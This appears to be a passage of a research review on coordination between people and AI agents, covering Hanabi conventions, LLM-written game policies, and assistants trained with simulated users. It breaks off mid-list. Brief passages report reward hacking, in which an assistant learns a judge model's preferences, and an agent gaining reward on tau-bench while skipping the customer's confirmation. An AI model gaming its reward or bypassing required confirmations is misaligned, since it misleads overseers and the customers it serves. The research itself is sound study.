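Five of the eight unseen copies would fail, so the literal chance of failure is 62.5%. If players in such positions actually failed 10% of the time, the gap would be 52.5 percentage points. The study calculated the literal chance exactly for every play in three collections of games.

| Who played the card | Partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in points |
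|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| Person | AI agent | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| AI agent | AI agent | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

People who played with people took large risks if hints are read literally, but those plays rarely failed. If they had chosen the card with the lowest literal risk on each turn, 15.6% of their plays would have failed, about three times the failure rate of the cards they did play.

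The figure for people with AI partners combines three agents with hand-written rules, and the gap differed widely among them. It was +24.1 points with Full, +20.2 with Intentional and +6.2 with Outer. Full and Intentional chose hints by predicting how the person would respond, while Outer gave the person information they lacked without predicting their response. People took similar literal risks with all three agents but failed 34% of the time with Outer, compared with 14% with Full. The gap was also 16 to 20 points smaller with Outer among people who had played with both Outer and one of the other agents, so the difference doesn't come from better players happening to get better partners.

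### What the gap leaves open

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond the literal hints, and the player uses only information revealed in the game. A lasting gap therefore means that at least one of these conditions fails, but it doesn't prove that the partners share a convention. A partner who prefers to hint playable cards also produces a positive gap. With such a partner, one simple program that always played the hinted card had a gap of +15.5 points.

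A larger gap doesn't mean better play. Full had a gap of +16.9 points on its own plays and failed 15% of the time. Intentional and Outer almost never played a card that could fail, so their gaps were zero and they almost never failed. The same caution explains much of the result for AI pairs. Those agents also followed hand-written rules, and 82% of their plays were certain to succeed by the literal reading. By contrast, the gaps for Off-Belief agents rose from +1.6 points at level 1 to +21.7 at level 5, a level the 2021 paper does not report.

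The difference between +26.2 and +16.4 also does not cleanly measure what people lose when their partner is a machine, because the two sets of games had different players. The human pairs came from hanab.live, whose community publishes and teaches its conventions. The games with AI partners came from an older experiment in which two people made 53% of the human plays.

The taught conventions seem to let strangers coordinate without practice. In an October 2026 follow-up, Fukushima and Puphal looked at pairs on hanab.live with one recorded game together and little other play in the collection. The gap for these pairs was still +22.1 points. Shared conventions had given them part of what two programs get from joint training.

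### Hints about a different card

Fukushima and Puphal also found a human convention that the Off-Belief agents had hardly learned. In a finesse, a player hints at one card to get the partner to play a different one, and the convention determines that card's position in the hand. People played an unhinted card immediately after a colour hint to another card 193 times. The literal chance of failure was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of these plays failed. Across all plays that followed a colour hint to a different card, the literal chance of failure exceeded the actual failure rate by 61.3 points for people and 13.7 points for level 5, which rarely made such plays.

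More levels of Off-Belief Learning might not teach agents the finesse, because the agent at each level interprets a hint according to what the previous level would have meant by it, and level 1 never starts a finesse. Agents may not need the finesse to score well, since level 5 averaged 24.16 with copies of itself, while the human pairs averaged 18.52. But an agent that doesn't know the finesse can still misread a person who uses it.

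If human proxies also lack the finesse, tests with them will miss such failures. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the games that Dizdarević and colleagues released. On plays after a colour hint to the newest card, the clone's gap was +59.9 points, much like level 5's. On plays after a colour hint to a different card, it was −5.7, compared with +61.3 for people. The clone had few examples of rare conventions to learn from.

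The clone was too erratic to play with its own copies, so it played with a level-5 agent, which hardly uses the finesse. Even a person who knew the convention perfectly might have failed after that agent's hints. In the earlier study, people with AI partners lost lives on 84% of the unhinted cards they played, more than the 72% that the literal reading predicted. The clone's failures may reflect how its partner played as well as what the clone failed to learn.

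The challenge's own proxies learned from about 60 times as many two-player games and were then trained further with reinforcement learning. Fukushima and Puphal did not test these proxies. Clones of level 5 kept more of its conventions as the number of training games grew. Measuring the convention gap in games between the proxies could show whether they still use the finesse, without recruiting any players.

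## Language models that write coordination programs

The Hanabi agents described so far learned their conventions from play or from records of play. A language model can also read about a convention and write a program that follows it. In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues reported that such programs from separate runs work well together, although no two had practised together.

### Writing a policy in two hours

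Chirra and colleagues used coding agents, which are language models connected to tools for writing, running and revising programs. Each run went as follows:

1. The model reads the rules of the game, what each player can see and do, and how the scoring works.
2. It writes a policy as a program, which can store what it has observed during a game.
3. It runs the program with a copy of itself, studies the scores and revises the code, logging the reason for each change.
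4. After two hours at most, it submits the version it expects to do best with partners from other runs.

The model's weights are frozen, so whatever it learns about the game has to go into the program. It has no access to the internet or the simulator's source code, and the finished program plays without the model's help. Each model wrote six programs per game, starting afresh each time with differently worded instructions.

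The scores in step 3 come only from self-play, which led to private conventions in the lever game. But the model is told in its instructions that the final partners will come from elsewhere, so it can reject a change that only helps with its own copies. In one log, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several alternative partners to test its program. Some could not read the program's signals, so the model added a rule to change the signal when a partner seemed not to understand it. The self-play score stayed at 180, so the model had no reason to add the rule based on that score alone.

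Fable used only about eight official evaluations per run, not counting tests it ran itself. But in Overcooked, one evaluation could cover 1,024 games, or about 23 hours of play at five steps a second, so a person could not easily take the copy's place here either.

### Kitchens with a hidden recipe

The first test used a harder version of Overcooked. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) had traced much of the difficulty separately trained agents had playing together in the original game to unfamiliar situations rather than conflicting conventions. The researchers collected situations from games between such agents and started new self-play games from them. In the Counter Circuit layout, this raised the score with agents from other training runs from 59 to 140, although no agent had trained with one from another run.

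Their new version limits what each player can see and changes the recipe at random. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so a team whose members misunderstand each other can score below zero. The six layouts come in three kinds. In Demo Cook, one player sees the recipe and can show it by putting the first ingredient in the pot. In Grounded Coordination, that player can press a button that displays the recipe for both players but deducts 5 points. In the Test-time layouts, the players have only signals with no fixed meaning and must work out a convention as they play.

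The table gives each program's or agent's average score with copies of itself, then with partners from other runs of the same method. For older methods, it shows only the best score with partners from other runs.

| Layout | Self-play | Best older method | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 112 | 198 / 197 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 / 40 | 62 | 202 / 193 | 212 / 203 |
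| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 46 | 139 / 130 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 83 | 147 / 130 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-time Simple | 145 / −81 | 7 | 172 / 168 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-time Wide | 194 / −30 | 23 | 209 / 120 | 231 / 218 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also beat every older method in all six layouts. Programs written by different models worked together too, scoring higher than any older method had between its own runs.

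In the Grounded Coordination layouts, the programs score a little lower with their own copies than self-play agents do. This is probably because the programs lose 5 points by pressing the button, whose meaning any partner can see, while self-play agents can avoid that loss by using a private code.

Self-play agents are a more informative comparison than agents from older methods that train with varied partners, because self-play agents had learned the game and still failed with strangers. In Demo Cook Simple, a Fictitious Co-Play agent scored only 22 even with its own copies, so it had barely learned to cook. The coding agents' results were uneven across layouts. In Test-time Wide, the score of Opus 5's programs dropped from 209 to 120, a larger loss than in any other layout.

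Chirra and colleagues also made two new layouts that the models could not have read about. Self-play agents fell from 90 to 31 in one and from 80 to 36 in the other, while Fable's programs fell from 76 to 64 and from 80 to 75.

### Agreeing on a signal during the game

The coding agents handled the Test-time layouts with ordinary code that tracks how the partner reacts. Gessler and colleagues had concluded that such layouts needed fundamentally new methods, because no fixed way of signalling works with every partner.

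One of Fable's programs signals to the cook which of two soups to make by placing markers on counters. A marker on the top counter always means the first soup. The program can signal the second by marking the middle counter, the bottom one or both. If the cook leaves the pot empty for 20 steps or adds the wrong ingredient, the program removes the markers and tries another pattern, up to four times a game.

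A program by GPT-6 Astra estimates how its partner reads the markers. Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities: the cook takes a certain marker to mean onion soup, takes it to mean another soup, or ignores markers. The program assigns probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.35 to seeing the cook start an onion soup in these three cases. If the cook does start one, the probability of the first reading rises from 1/3 to

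0.98 / (0.98 + 0.02 + 0.35) ≈ 0.73

Before each later update, the program mixes 15% of its starting estimate into its current one, in case the partner changes its mind. A second onion soup raises the probability to about 0.87.

The same program adjusts when it is the cook. If the markers change after cooking has begun and stay changed, it treats this as a correction and revises its interpretation of them. Two such programs can therefore adapt to each other within a single game, as two people would. But the rules for adapting are fixed in advance, and nothing carries over to the next game.

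### Remembering cards in Yokai

Yokai is a cooperative memory game in which players try to bring all face-down cards of each colour together. They look at cards privately, move them and give limited hints. A player has to decide when to end the game without seeing what the partner has seen. A program written by Astra uses the partner's moves as evidence. If the partner has looked at two cards and puts them next to each other, the program assumes they probably have the same colour.

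With nine cards and perfect memory of what they had seen, self-play agents scored 7.5 with their own copies and 1.6 with agents from other runs. When paired across runs, the best older method scored 4.8 and Astra's programs scored 7.3. With imperfect memory, the older methods scored at most 0.3 even with their own copies, while Fable's programs scored 6.9 across runs. Pairs of people had averaged 5.7 in the imperfect-memory version, but over only 25 games, none of which paired a person with a program.

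### Hanabi with written conventions

Programs can agree on the meaning of a marker while playing Overcooked, but one misread hint in Hanabi can lose the team one of its lives. Many players on hanab.live therefore learn the H-group conventions, which their community has published in numbered levels. Level 1 explains, for example, how to tell which card a hint is mainly about and whether to play that card or keep it.

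Chirra and colleagues gave the coding agents this document in some runs and only the rules of the game in others. Under the standard scoring rules, they then paired the agents' programs with either Dizdarević and colleagues' human proxies or the Will-Hanabi bot, a program from the Hanabi community that follows the Level 1 conventions.

| Agent | With partners from other runs | With the human proxies | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
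|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable, rules only | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable, with conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Astra, rules only | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| Astra, with conventions | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Hybrid based on Astra | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Reading the document brought Fable's score with the bot close to 21.05, the bot's score with copies of itself. Fable and the bot had not trained together, so the document replaced joint training in this case. However, the bot was an unusually convenient partner because it follows the document Fable had read.

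The document made much less difference with the human proxies, and Fable's programs did slightly worse with it. The proxies imitate many players, who may use other conventions or apply the document's loosely. If so, a program that strictly follows the document will sometimes read too much into a hint.

Less capable models could not turn the conventions document into a good program. When GPT-5.5 had the document, the scores of its programs when paired with copies of themselves fell from 16.76 to 11.40. For the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, they fell from 13.82 to 1.54. Stronger models also recalled the conventions better than they applied them. Four models earned 83% to 89% of the points on questions about what the conventions are, but only 42% to 75% on worked examples.

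The conventions also led the programs to use the finesse, which Off-Belief agents had hardly learned. In three-player games with the document, Astra's programs started 43% of the possible finesses, and the team completed 32%. Without it, they started fewer than 1% and completed none.

### Combining a program with self-play

The programs score between 18 and 22 points in Hanabi, both with their own copies and with partners from other runs, while the best older methods score about 24. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write explicit rules for drawing conclusions from a long series of moves. A neural network can learn to draw these conclusions from billions of practice steps, but self-play does not teach it the conventions people use.

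Their hybrid method trains a network in self-play and adds a penalty when it departs from the program's choices:

training loss = self-play loss + 0.2 × (−log π(program's move))

Here π is the probability the network gives to the move the program would make. If that probability is 0.9, the penalty is about 0.02, and if it is 0.1, the penalty is 0.46. The network can still choose a different move when that move earns enough extra points. The penalty resembles the one that kept Hu, Wu and colleagues' agent close to a clone of human players, but it uses a program based on a written document instead of the clone.

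The hybrid nearly matched the older methods when paired with partners from other runs, and it scored higher than the program with both outside partners. Its lead over Off-Belief Learning with the proxies may be smaller than in the table, since Dizdarević and colleagues had measured 21.04 for a level-4 agent. They also trained an agent on their full collection of human games that scored 22.59, so written conventions have not yet outperformed a large set of recorded games. In games with four or five players, the hybrid still scored higher than the program when each played with copies of itself, but slightly lower when each played with the Will-Hanabi bot.

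### Earlier failures on simpler games

Slightly older models had done much worse in earlier tests. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* covers nine small games, including the cat-and-dog game, in which removing the barrier earns a safe 5 points and using a shared lamp code earns 10. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each wrote programs for both roles in a single attempt. The programs averaged 9.75 points when paired with the program for the other role from the same run, 2.41 with programs from other runs of the same model, and −0.51 with programs by other models.

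The models had looked for a natural lamp code and found different ones. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", and so matched "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which matches "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order could not reliably decide between the codes, because it depends on the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Chirra and colleagues attribute their better results to both stronger models and repeated revision. When they asked for a program in a single attempt, Astra still beat the best older method in nine of ten games. Across three models, revision improved on the single attempt in 25 of 30 comparisons.

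But stronger models do not always coordinate better. When the models chose moves directly in the cat-and-dog game, GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75% of the time, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 11% of the time at its high reasoning setting. Opus 5 went from 0% at the low setting to 74% at the high one. Yet Sol's programs did well in Grounded Coordination, a longer version of the same problem, scoring 130 between runs even when the model wrote them in one attempt. One reason may be the size of the penalty for being clear, which is a quarter of the reward for a soup when using the kitchen button and half of the prize when removing the barrier.

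Language models have also done worse in Hanabi when choosing each move themselves. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, and the best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with 18 to 23 for experienced people. Teams kept their points after losing all their lives, so the models would have scored lower under the standard rules. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 3.7 points lower when they had to keep track of the cards without help from the game software, which a program can do without error.

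Ramesh and colleagues had one encouraging result from mixing two language models in a team. Teams of o4-mini players averaged 11.3 points and teams of Grok-3-mini players averaged 14.9. When the researchers replaced one o4-mini player with Grok-3-mini, the team scored between those averages, whereas mixing self-trained agents often ruins a team's score. They tested only this one combination of models.

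### Why reading might replace practice

The best argument for general ability is that a language model already has some of the background that people use when they meet a stranger. Given only the rules of Hanabi, Fable wrote a program that scored 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot, compared with 5.19 for Off-Belief Learning, although the two scored about the same with the human proxies. Fable had probably read about human conventions during its original training.

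Memorised solutions are less likely to explain the results in Overcooked. The Claude models named all six layouts and Astra could not name any, but no model could draw one exactly.

Agreement between programs doesn't show that a person would agree with them, because the models learned from much the same text and may share habits that people lack. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) reports that isolated copies of one model could pass hints to each other in words, but that pairs of different models did consistently worse. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of one model usually did better than standard game theory predicts in two-player games without communication. They were far less reliable in teams, and larger models were not consistently better.

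In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 models with people on problems like Schelling's question about where to meet in New York. The models often coordinated as well as people or better, but consistently failed when the obvious choice depended on culture or on common sense about numbers. Aharon and colleagues warn against assuming that models share the background people rely on.

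A capable model also needs the right goal. When Chirra and colleagues asked the models to maximise only their self-play score in Overcooked, the more capable ones scored higher with their own copies but lost more of that score with partners from other runs. Greater ability helped them find private conventions as well as avoid them.

A shared written rule can help even where no community has published its conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tested an instruction to avoid any signal or division of roles that could just as well be reversed. With this instruction, every pairing of four models earned the safe 5 points in the cat-and-dog game. But the same instruction lowered GPT-5.2's average from about 83 points to 50 in a ten-round version, where partners had time to settle on a code, because the model kept choosing the safe option.

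### No person took part

No live person played with any of the programs. Their partners were other programs, the Will-Hanabi bot and the human proxies. Nobody has yet checked the proxies against real players. Chirra and colleagues say their results are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world.

Some of the programs' rules look risky with a human partner. Fable's marker program changes its signal after 20 steps without a response, which is four seconds at the speed of the earlier Overcooked studies. A person still working out the first pattern would then see a different one. In Hanabi, a person may know the H-group conventions but forget one under pressure, or follow a different version. Testing the programs with people should be inexpensive, since the finished programs run without a language model and could play in the same kind of online experiment as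 earlier agents.

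## Chat assistants trained with simulated users

A chat assistant can also learn to do well with an artificial partner without getting any better with people. Two research groups trained assistants with role-players, which are user simulators that only follow instructions to act like a user, and then tested the assistants with people. Only one group found an improvement.

### Scoring a reply by what follows it

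Training on human ratings usually rewards one reply at a time, so a finished wedding speech can be rated higher than a question that would have led to a better speech. In an example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately writes one that also changes the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. The user objects, but the final version is still wrong. The assistant trained by Wu and colleagues begins by asking which splitting tool to use and how to handle errors, and its final function passes every test. A judge model that saw only each model's first reply rated the ready-made function higher.

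Wu and colleagues instead score a reply by simulating the turns that come after it. If h is the conversation so far, m the reply and g the user's goal, then

reward for m = average over simulated continuations f of R(h + m + f, g)

where R scores the conversation as a whole:

R = success at the task − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + engagement

Success depends on the final result, such as whether the code passes its tests. The second term penalises long conversations by counting tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. For code, λ is 0.0005, so 1,000 tokens subtract half a point. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

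Each reply gets three simulated continuations of up to two more turns. Suppose the ready-made function leads to working code in one of the three, and the question leads to working code in all three. The function then scores 0.33 for success and the question scores 1. Without the continuations, both would score 0, because the function is wrong and the question contains no code.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the user, with instructions to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and mention personal preferences. In writing tasks, it also received the finished article it was supposed to want. Real users often have only a rough idea of what they want, so they cannot compare a draft with a finished version.

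### A study with 201 writers

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants: the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the same model instructed to ask questions, or the version trained with simulated users. Of those who used the trained version, 56.9% gave their document one of the top marks for quality, compared with 39.3% for the plain model. Wu and colleagues report this gap of 17.6 percentage points as a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction. People who used the trained version also finished 10.4% faster than those who used the plain model.

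The average ratings were much closer. Microsoft's *CollabLLM* article reports that the trained version led the better of the other two by 0.12 points out of ten for document quality and 0.14 for the interaction. About 67 people rated each assistant. If their ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of such a gap would be √(2/67) ≈ 0.17, so leads this small could easily be due to chance.

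It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from practice with a simulated user. In the training conversations that Wu and colleagues generated, the much stronger GPT-4o played the assistant, so Llama may have improved partly by imitating it. The trained model also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. One participant complained of having to repeat information.

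### The user decides what happens next

Suh and colleagues varied only the simulated user, to find out how much it matters. They describe a conversation as a series of states. If oₜ is everything up to the user's message number t, and aₜ is the assistant's reply, then

oₜ₊₁ = oₜ + aₜ + the user's next message

After the assistant chooses aₜ, the user writes the next message with probability P(message | oₜ, aₜ). This is why Suh and colleagues call the user the transition function. In Overcooked, the game's rules and the partner together determine what happens after a move, but in a chat without tools the user alone does. If a simulator's P differs from that of real people, the assistant is trained in a different environment from the one in which it will be used.

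Suppose a quick draft always earns 6 points, while a question earns 9 if the user answers it and 4 if the user ignores it. With a simulated user who answers 95% of questions, asking earns

0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 4 = 8.75

and the assistant learns to ask. If real people answer only 30% of questions, asking earns

0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.5

and the assistant should have written the draft.

Models that play users tend to be this cooperative because developers trained them to be helpful assistants. They also write too much. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing the user of a search system wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users.

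### One assistant, four simulators

Suh and colleagues made copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and trained each with a different simulator. The simulators were all based on the same model with 14 billion weights. Each simulated conversation had a purpose, which another model summarised from a real conversation in the WildChat collection. The simulator and the two judge models that scored the conversation from 0 to 10 were given the purpose, but the assistant had to infer it.

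- The basic role-player wrote all the user's messages, following instructions adapted from those of Wu and colleagues.
- The second role-player started with a real user's opening message and wrote the rest.
- The third also received a personality, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.
- The fine-tuned simulator started with a real opening message too, but had first trained on about 269,000 real conversations.

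Fine-tuning here is behaviour cloning applied to chat. The model learns to produce the person's next message and to signal the end of the conversation where the person stopped. The fine-tuned simulator usually stopped at the right point, whereas the role-players almost never ended a conversation themselves.

One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations. Wu and colleagues paid $10 for each conversation with a person, and these lasted 28.4 minutes on average. At that rate, using people for one run would cost $1 million and take about 47,000 hours.

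### What people preferred

In the human study, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement. After each message, they chose the better of the replies from two anonymous assistants, and the conversation continued from there for at least five turns. In the percentages below, a tie counts as half a win.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
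| Trained with the basic role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator, against basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Practice with the basic role-player therefore made no detectable difference to people, although it greatly raised the assistant's scores in training. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and more aware of context, but some found its answers too long when they wanted short ones.

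People compared single replies in this test, a weakness it shares with ordinary ratings. The test also does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The fine-tuned simulator, unlike the basic role-player, started with real opening messages, and the human study left out the two other role-players.

WildBench, an automatic test, helps to separate the two effects. It contains 1,024 real conversations that lack only the assistant's last reply, each with a checklist of about 11 requirements for that reply. The table shows the WildBench results and the judges' scores, out of 100, when Suh and colleagues paired the assistants with two of the simulators.

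| Simulator in training | WildBench wins against untrained | Requirements met | Score with the basic role-player | Score with a new fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-player | 55.4% | 53.6% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-player with real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Role-player with real openings and personalities | 61.3% | 57.7% | 87.6 | 76.8 |
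| Fine-tuned simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.8 |

Real openings account for 3 percentage points of the 7.9-point gap in requirements met between the basic role-player and the fine-tuned simulator. Most of the rest probably comes from how the simulated user continues the conversation. WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator somewhat, because the benchmark's conversations come from the same collection as the simulator's training data, though Suh and colleagues kept the two sets separate.

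The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained with the basic role-player, and 10.2 more in editing. The two did not differ significantly in maths or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those subjects depends mostly on the ability to solve the problem, which practice with a simulated user does little to improve.

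They also trained an assistant in the ordinary way, by rewarding single replies to real conversations. It met 61.0% of the requirements, almost as many as the best assistant in the table and more than any assistant trained with a role-player. WildBench suits this method because it asks for only one reply. Even so, looking ahead in the conversation did not help here when the simulated future was unrealistic.

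This makes the improvement in Wu and colleagues' study harder to explain, because their role-player had much the same instructions as the basic one in the later study. GPT-4o's example replies may have caused the improvement. Wu and colleagues also trained their assistant on document writing, the task people used to test it, while the later study's assistants practised general conversation.

### Larger simulators and unfamiliar ones

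A better language model does not necessarily make a better simulated user. Suh and colleagues tried newer models with 14 and 32 billion weights as the role-player with personalities. The resulting assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of the requirements, compared with 57.7% before, which is not a significant gain. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%, and the one trained with the largest simulator was significantly better than the other two. A larger role-player may just write more fluently, whereas a larger fine-tuned model predicts more accurately what people write.

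The last two columns of the WildBench table are a form of cross-play. With the basic role-player, all the trained assistants score between 87.6 and 88.7, so a developer who tested only with that simulator would see hardly any difference between them. With the simulator in the last column, which none of them had encountered in training, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scores 9.8 points higher than the one trained with the basic role-player. Swapping simulators takes little effort, and in this case it ranked the assistants in the same order as people did.

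Human data also made a small simulator more useful for training than a much stronger model. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained agents in eight environments, either with GPT-5.5 as the user or with a much smaller simulator that had learned from human conversations. The agents trained with the smaller simulator did better with all nine simulators that neither group had trained with. Tests are also too easy when models play the users. The same agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real users and 82% to 84% with strong models as users.

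The personalities resemble the varied partners that worked well in Overcooked, and they helped a little. But there were only a handful of them, while Strouse and colleagues used 96 partners, so a much larger variety might narrow the gap with the fine-tuned simulator.

Fine-tuned simulators sound natural but are poor at keeping to an assigned task, according to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), which proposes further reinforcement learning as a remedy. Their predictions may also become unreliable as training changes the assistant's replies. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns, which leaves less room for errors to build up. But an assistant trained on at most two simulated turns at a time cannot learn a strategy that takes five turns to work.

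### Users who leave things out

Real users often omit details that an assistant needs, so it seems sensible to train assistants with simulated users who do the same. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, tested this with customer-service agents that use software tools. One set of tasks came from an online shop, and the other involved booking trains, hotels and restaurants. A language model played the customer, and a program gave each sentence of its replies up to a 40% chance of being replaced by the word "inaudible". The model was not told which sentences had been replaced.

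The table shows the share of tasks that agents based on a model with 4 billion weights completed.

| Sentences lost in training | Shop, full replies | Shop, 40% lost | Bookings, full replies | Bookings, 40% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Every agent did worse when sentences were missing from replies, and practising with incomplete replies did not help. In the booking tasks, telling agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask about five times as often when a sentence was missing, but changed their success rate by less than 2 percentage points.

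The timing of requests to repeat mattered. Bao and colleagues went back to 150 points in booking conversations where a needed detail seemed to have been lost. Restoring the customer's full reply raised the success rate by 11 percentage points. A single request to repeat at that point recovered 41% of this gain, though only 25% in the 105 cases that passed a later check. Asking after every lost sentence recovered 12%.

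Ordinary GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, gives little guidance about such moments. Every turn in a successful conversation gets the same credit, including a pointless repeated search. The method that Bao and colleagues propose, STAGPO, has the agent write a private note before each action. The note records what the task needs, what is still missing and what the agent has tried. If turns from at least three attempts have matching notes, the program compares how those attempts ended:

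credit for a turn = credit for the conversation + (G − average G of the matching turns) / σ

G is the final reward multiplied by 0.95 once for each remaining turn, and σ is the spread of rewards for that task. Suppose three attempts reach a point where the travel date is missing. One agent asks for the date and completes the booking three turns later, so G is 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. The other two repeat a failed search and never finish, so G is 0. The average is 0.29, so asking gains 0.57/σ in extra credit and each repeated search loses 0.29/σ.

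When 40% of sentences were lost in both training and testing, a booking agent with 2 billion weights completed 76.8% of tasks after training with STAGPO and 72.0% after GRPO. With full replies, it completed 84.1% after STAGPO and 78.7% after GRPO. An agent that wrote the notes but trained with ordinary GRPO reached only 60.1%, so the notes alone did not help. The 4.8-point lead in the test with lost sentences should be treated with some caution, because three runs of one ordinary configuration differed by up to 6.1 points. However, all three STAGPO runs beat every other method in that test.

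These results are consistent with the finding that realistic simulators help, because deleting sentences at random makes a simulated user harder to serve but not more like a real person. People who forget to mention a date don't mark the omission, and they may not know the date when the agent asks. All the customers in this study were simulated.

### Simulators that judge each reply

Training can use information about a simulated user that a real user would keep private. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) invents beliefs and goals for a simulated user and reveals them to a teacher model. An assistant then learns from the teacher's replies without seeing this information. The method improved results on benchmarks of how well models adapt to users, but the evaluation did not include live users.

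*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden information as a reward. Before each new message, the simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5 and whether the assistant followed the instructions. To create training examples, Naous and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write such assessments for about 239,000 turns in real conversations. Gemini labelled 85% of users' reactions as neutral, so it is hard to tell from the messages alone whether people were satisfied.

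They then compared the simulator's ratings with the ratings people gave in 909 conversations about maths and document writing. The correlation was 0.38 for the smallest simulator, which has 4 billion weights, and 0.24 for a role-player of the same size. At the largest size, 27 billion weights, it was 0.38 for the simulator and 0.34 for the role-player. The simulator's ratings therefore reflect some of what people think, but would often be wrong about a particular conversation.

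Finally, Naous and colleagues used the smallest simulator to train an assistant with 1.5 billion weights and tested it on WildBench.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 28.8% |
| Role-player | Separate judge model | 39.8% |
| Role-player | Its own ratings | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned, without assessments | Separate judge model | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned, with assessments | Separate judge model | 41.1% |
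| Fine-tuned, with assessments | Its own ratings | 41.4% |

The clearest benefit is that training without a separate judge took less than half as many calculations. The gains in quality are small, and the fine-tuned simulator without assessments beat the role-player by only 0.8 percentage points. Using an assistant of the same size, Suh and colleagues had found a gap of 5.1 points between a fine-tuned simulator and a role-player that also started from real opening messages. The two studies used different simulators and judges, so the usual size of fine-tuning's advantage remains uncertain.

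Using one model as both user and judge also raises the risk of reward hacking, where the assistant earns high scores in ways its designers did not want. Suh and colleagues used different judge models for training and testing to reduce this risk. Naous and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro both to write the assessments the simulator learned from and to mark the final test, so some of the small improvement may come from learning what Gemini prefers.

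## Real people put in place of simulated customers

The most direct way to compare simulated users with people is to give both the same task with the same assistant. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents in which a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer and compared the results with those of 31 simulators.

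### A customer with hidden instructions

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. The customer has an instruction that the agent cannot see.

In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more, but she wants to know both amounts. The shop accepts only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent should return the bottle and tell her the two figures, $54.04 and $41.64. A program then calculates

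reward = (1 if the database is in the expected final state, otherwise 0) × (1 if the agent's messages contain the expected figures, otherwise 0)

Yao and colleagues note that an agent can get the reward while breaking the rules, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

### How the index works

Zhou and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each participant read a task's instruction, played the customer with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent, and then filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for 495 conversations in total.

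A program searched the customers' messages for words and patterns that belong to four kinds of behaviour:

- Communication style includes the length of messages, polite words and the use of dashes.
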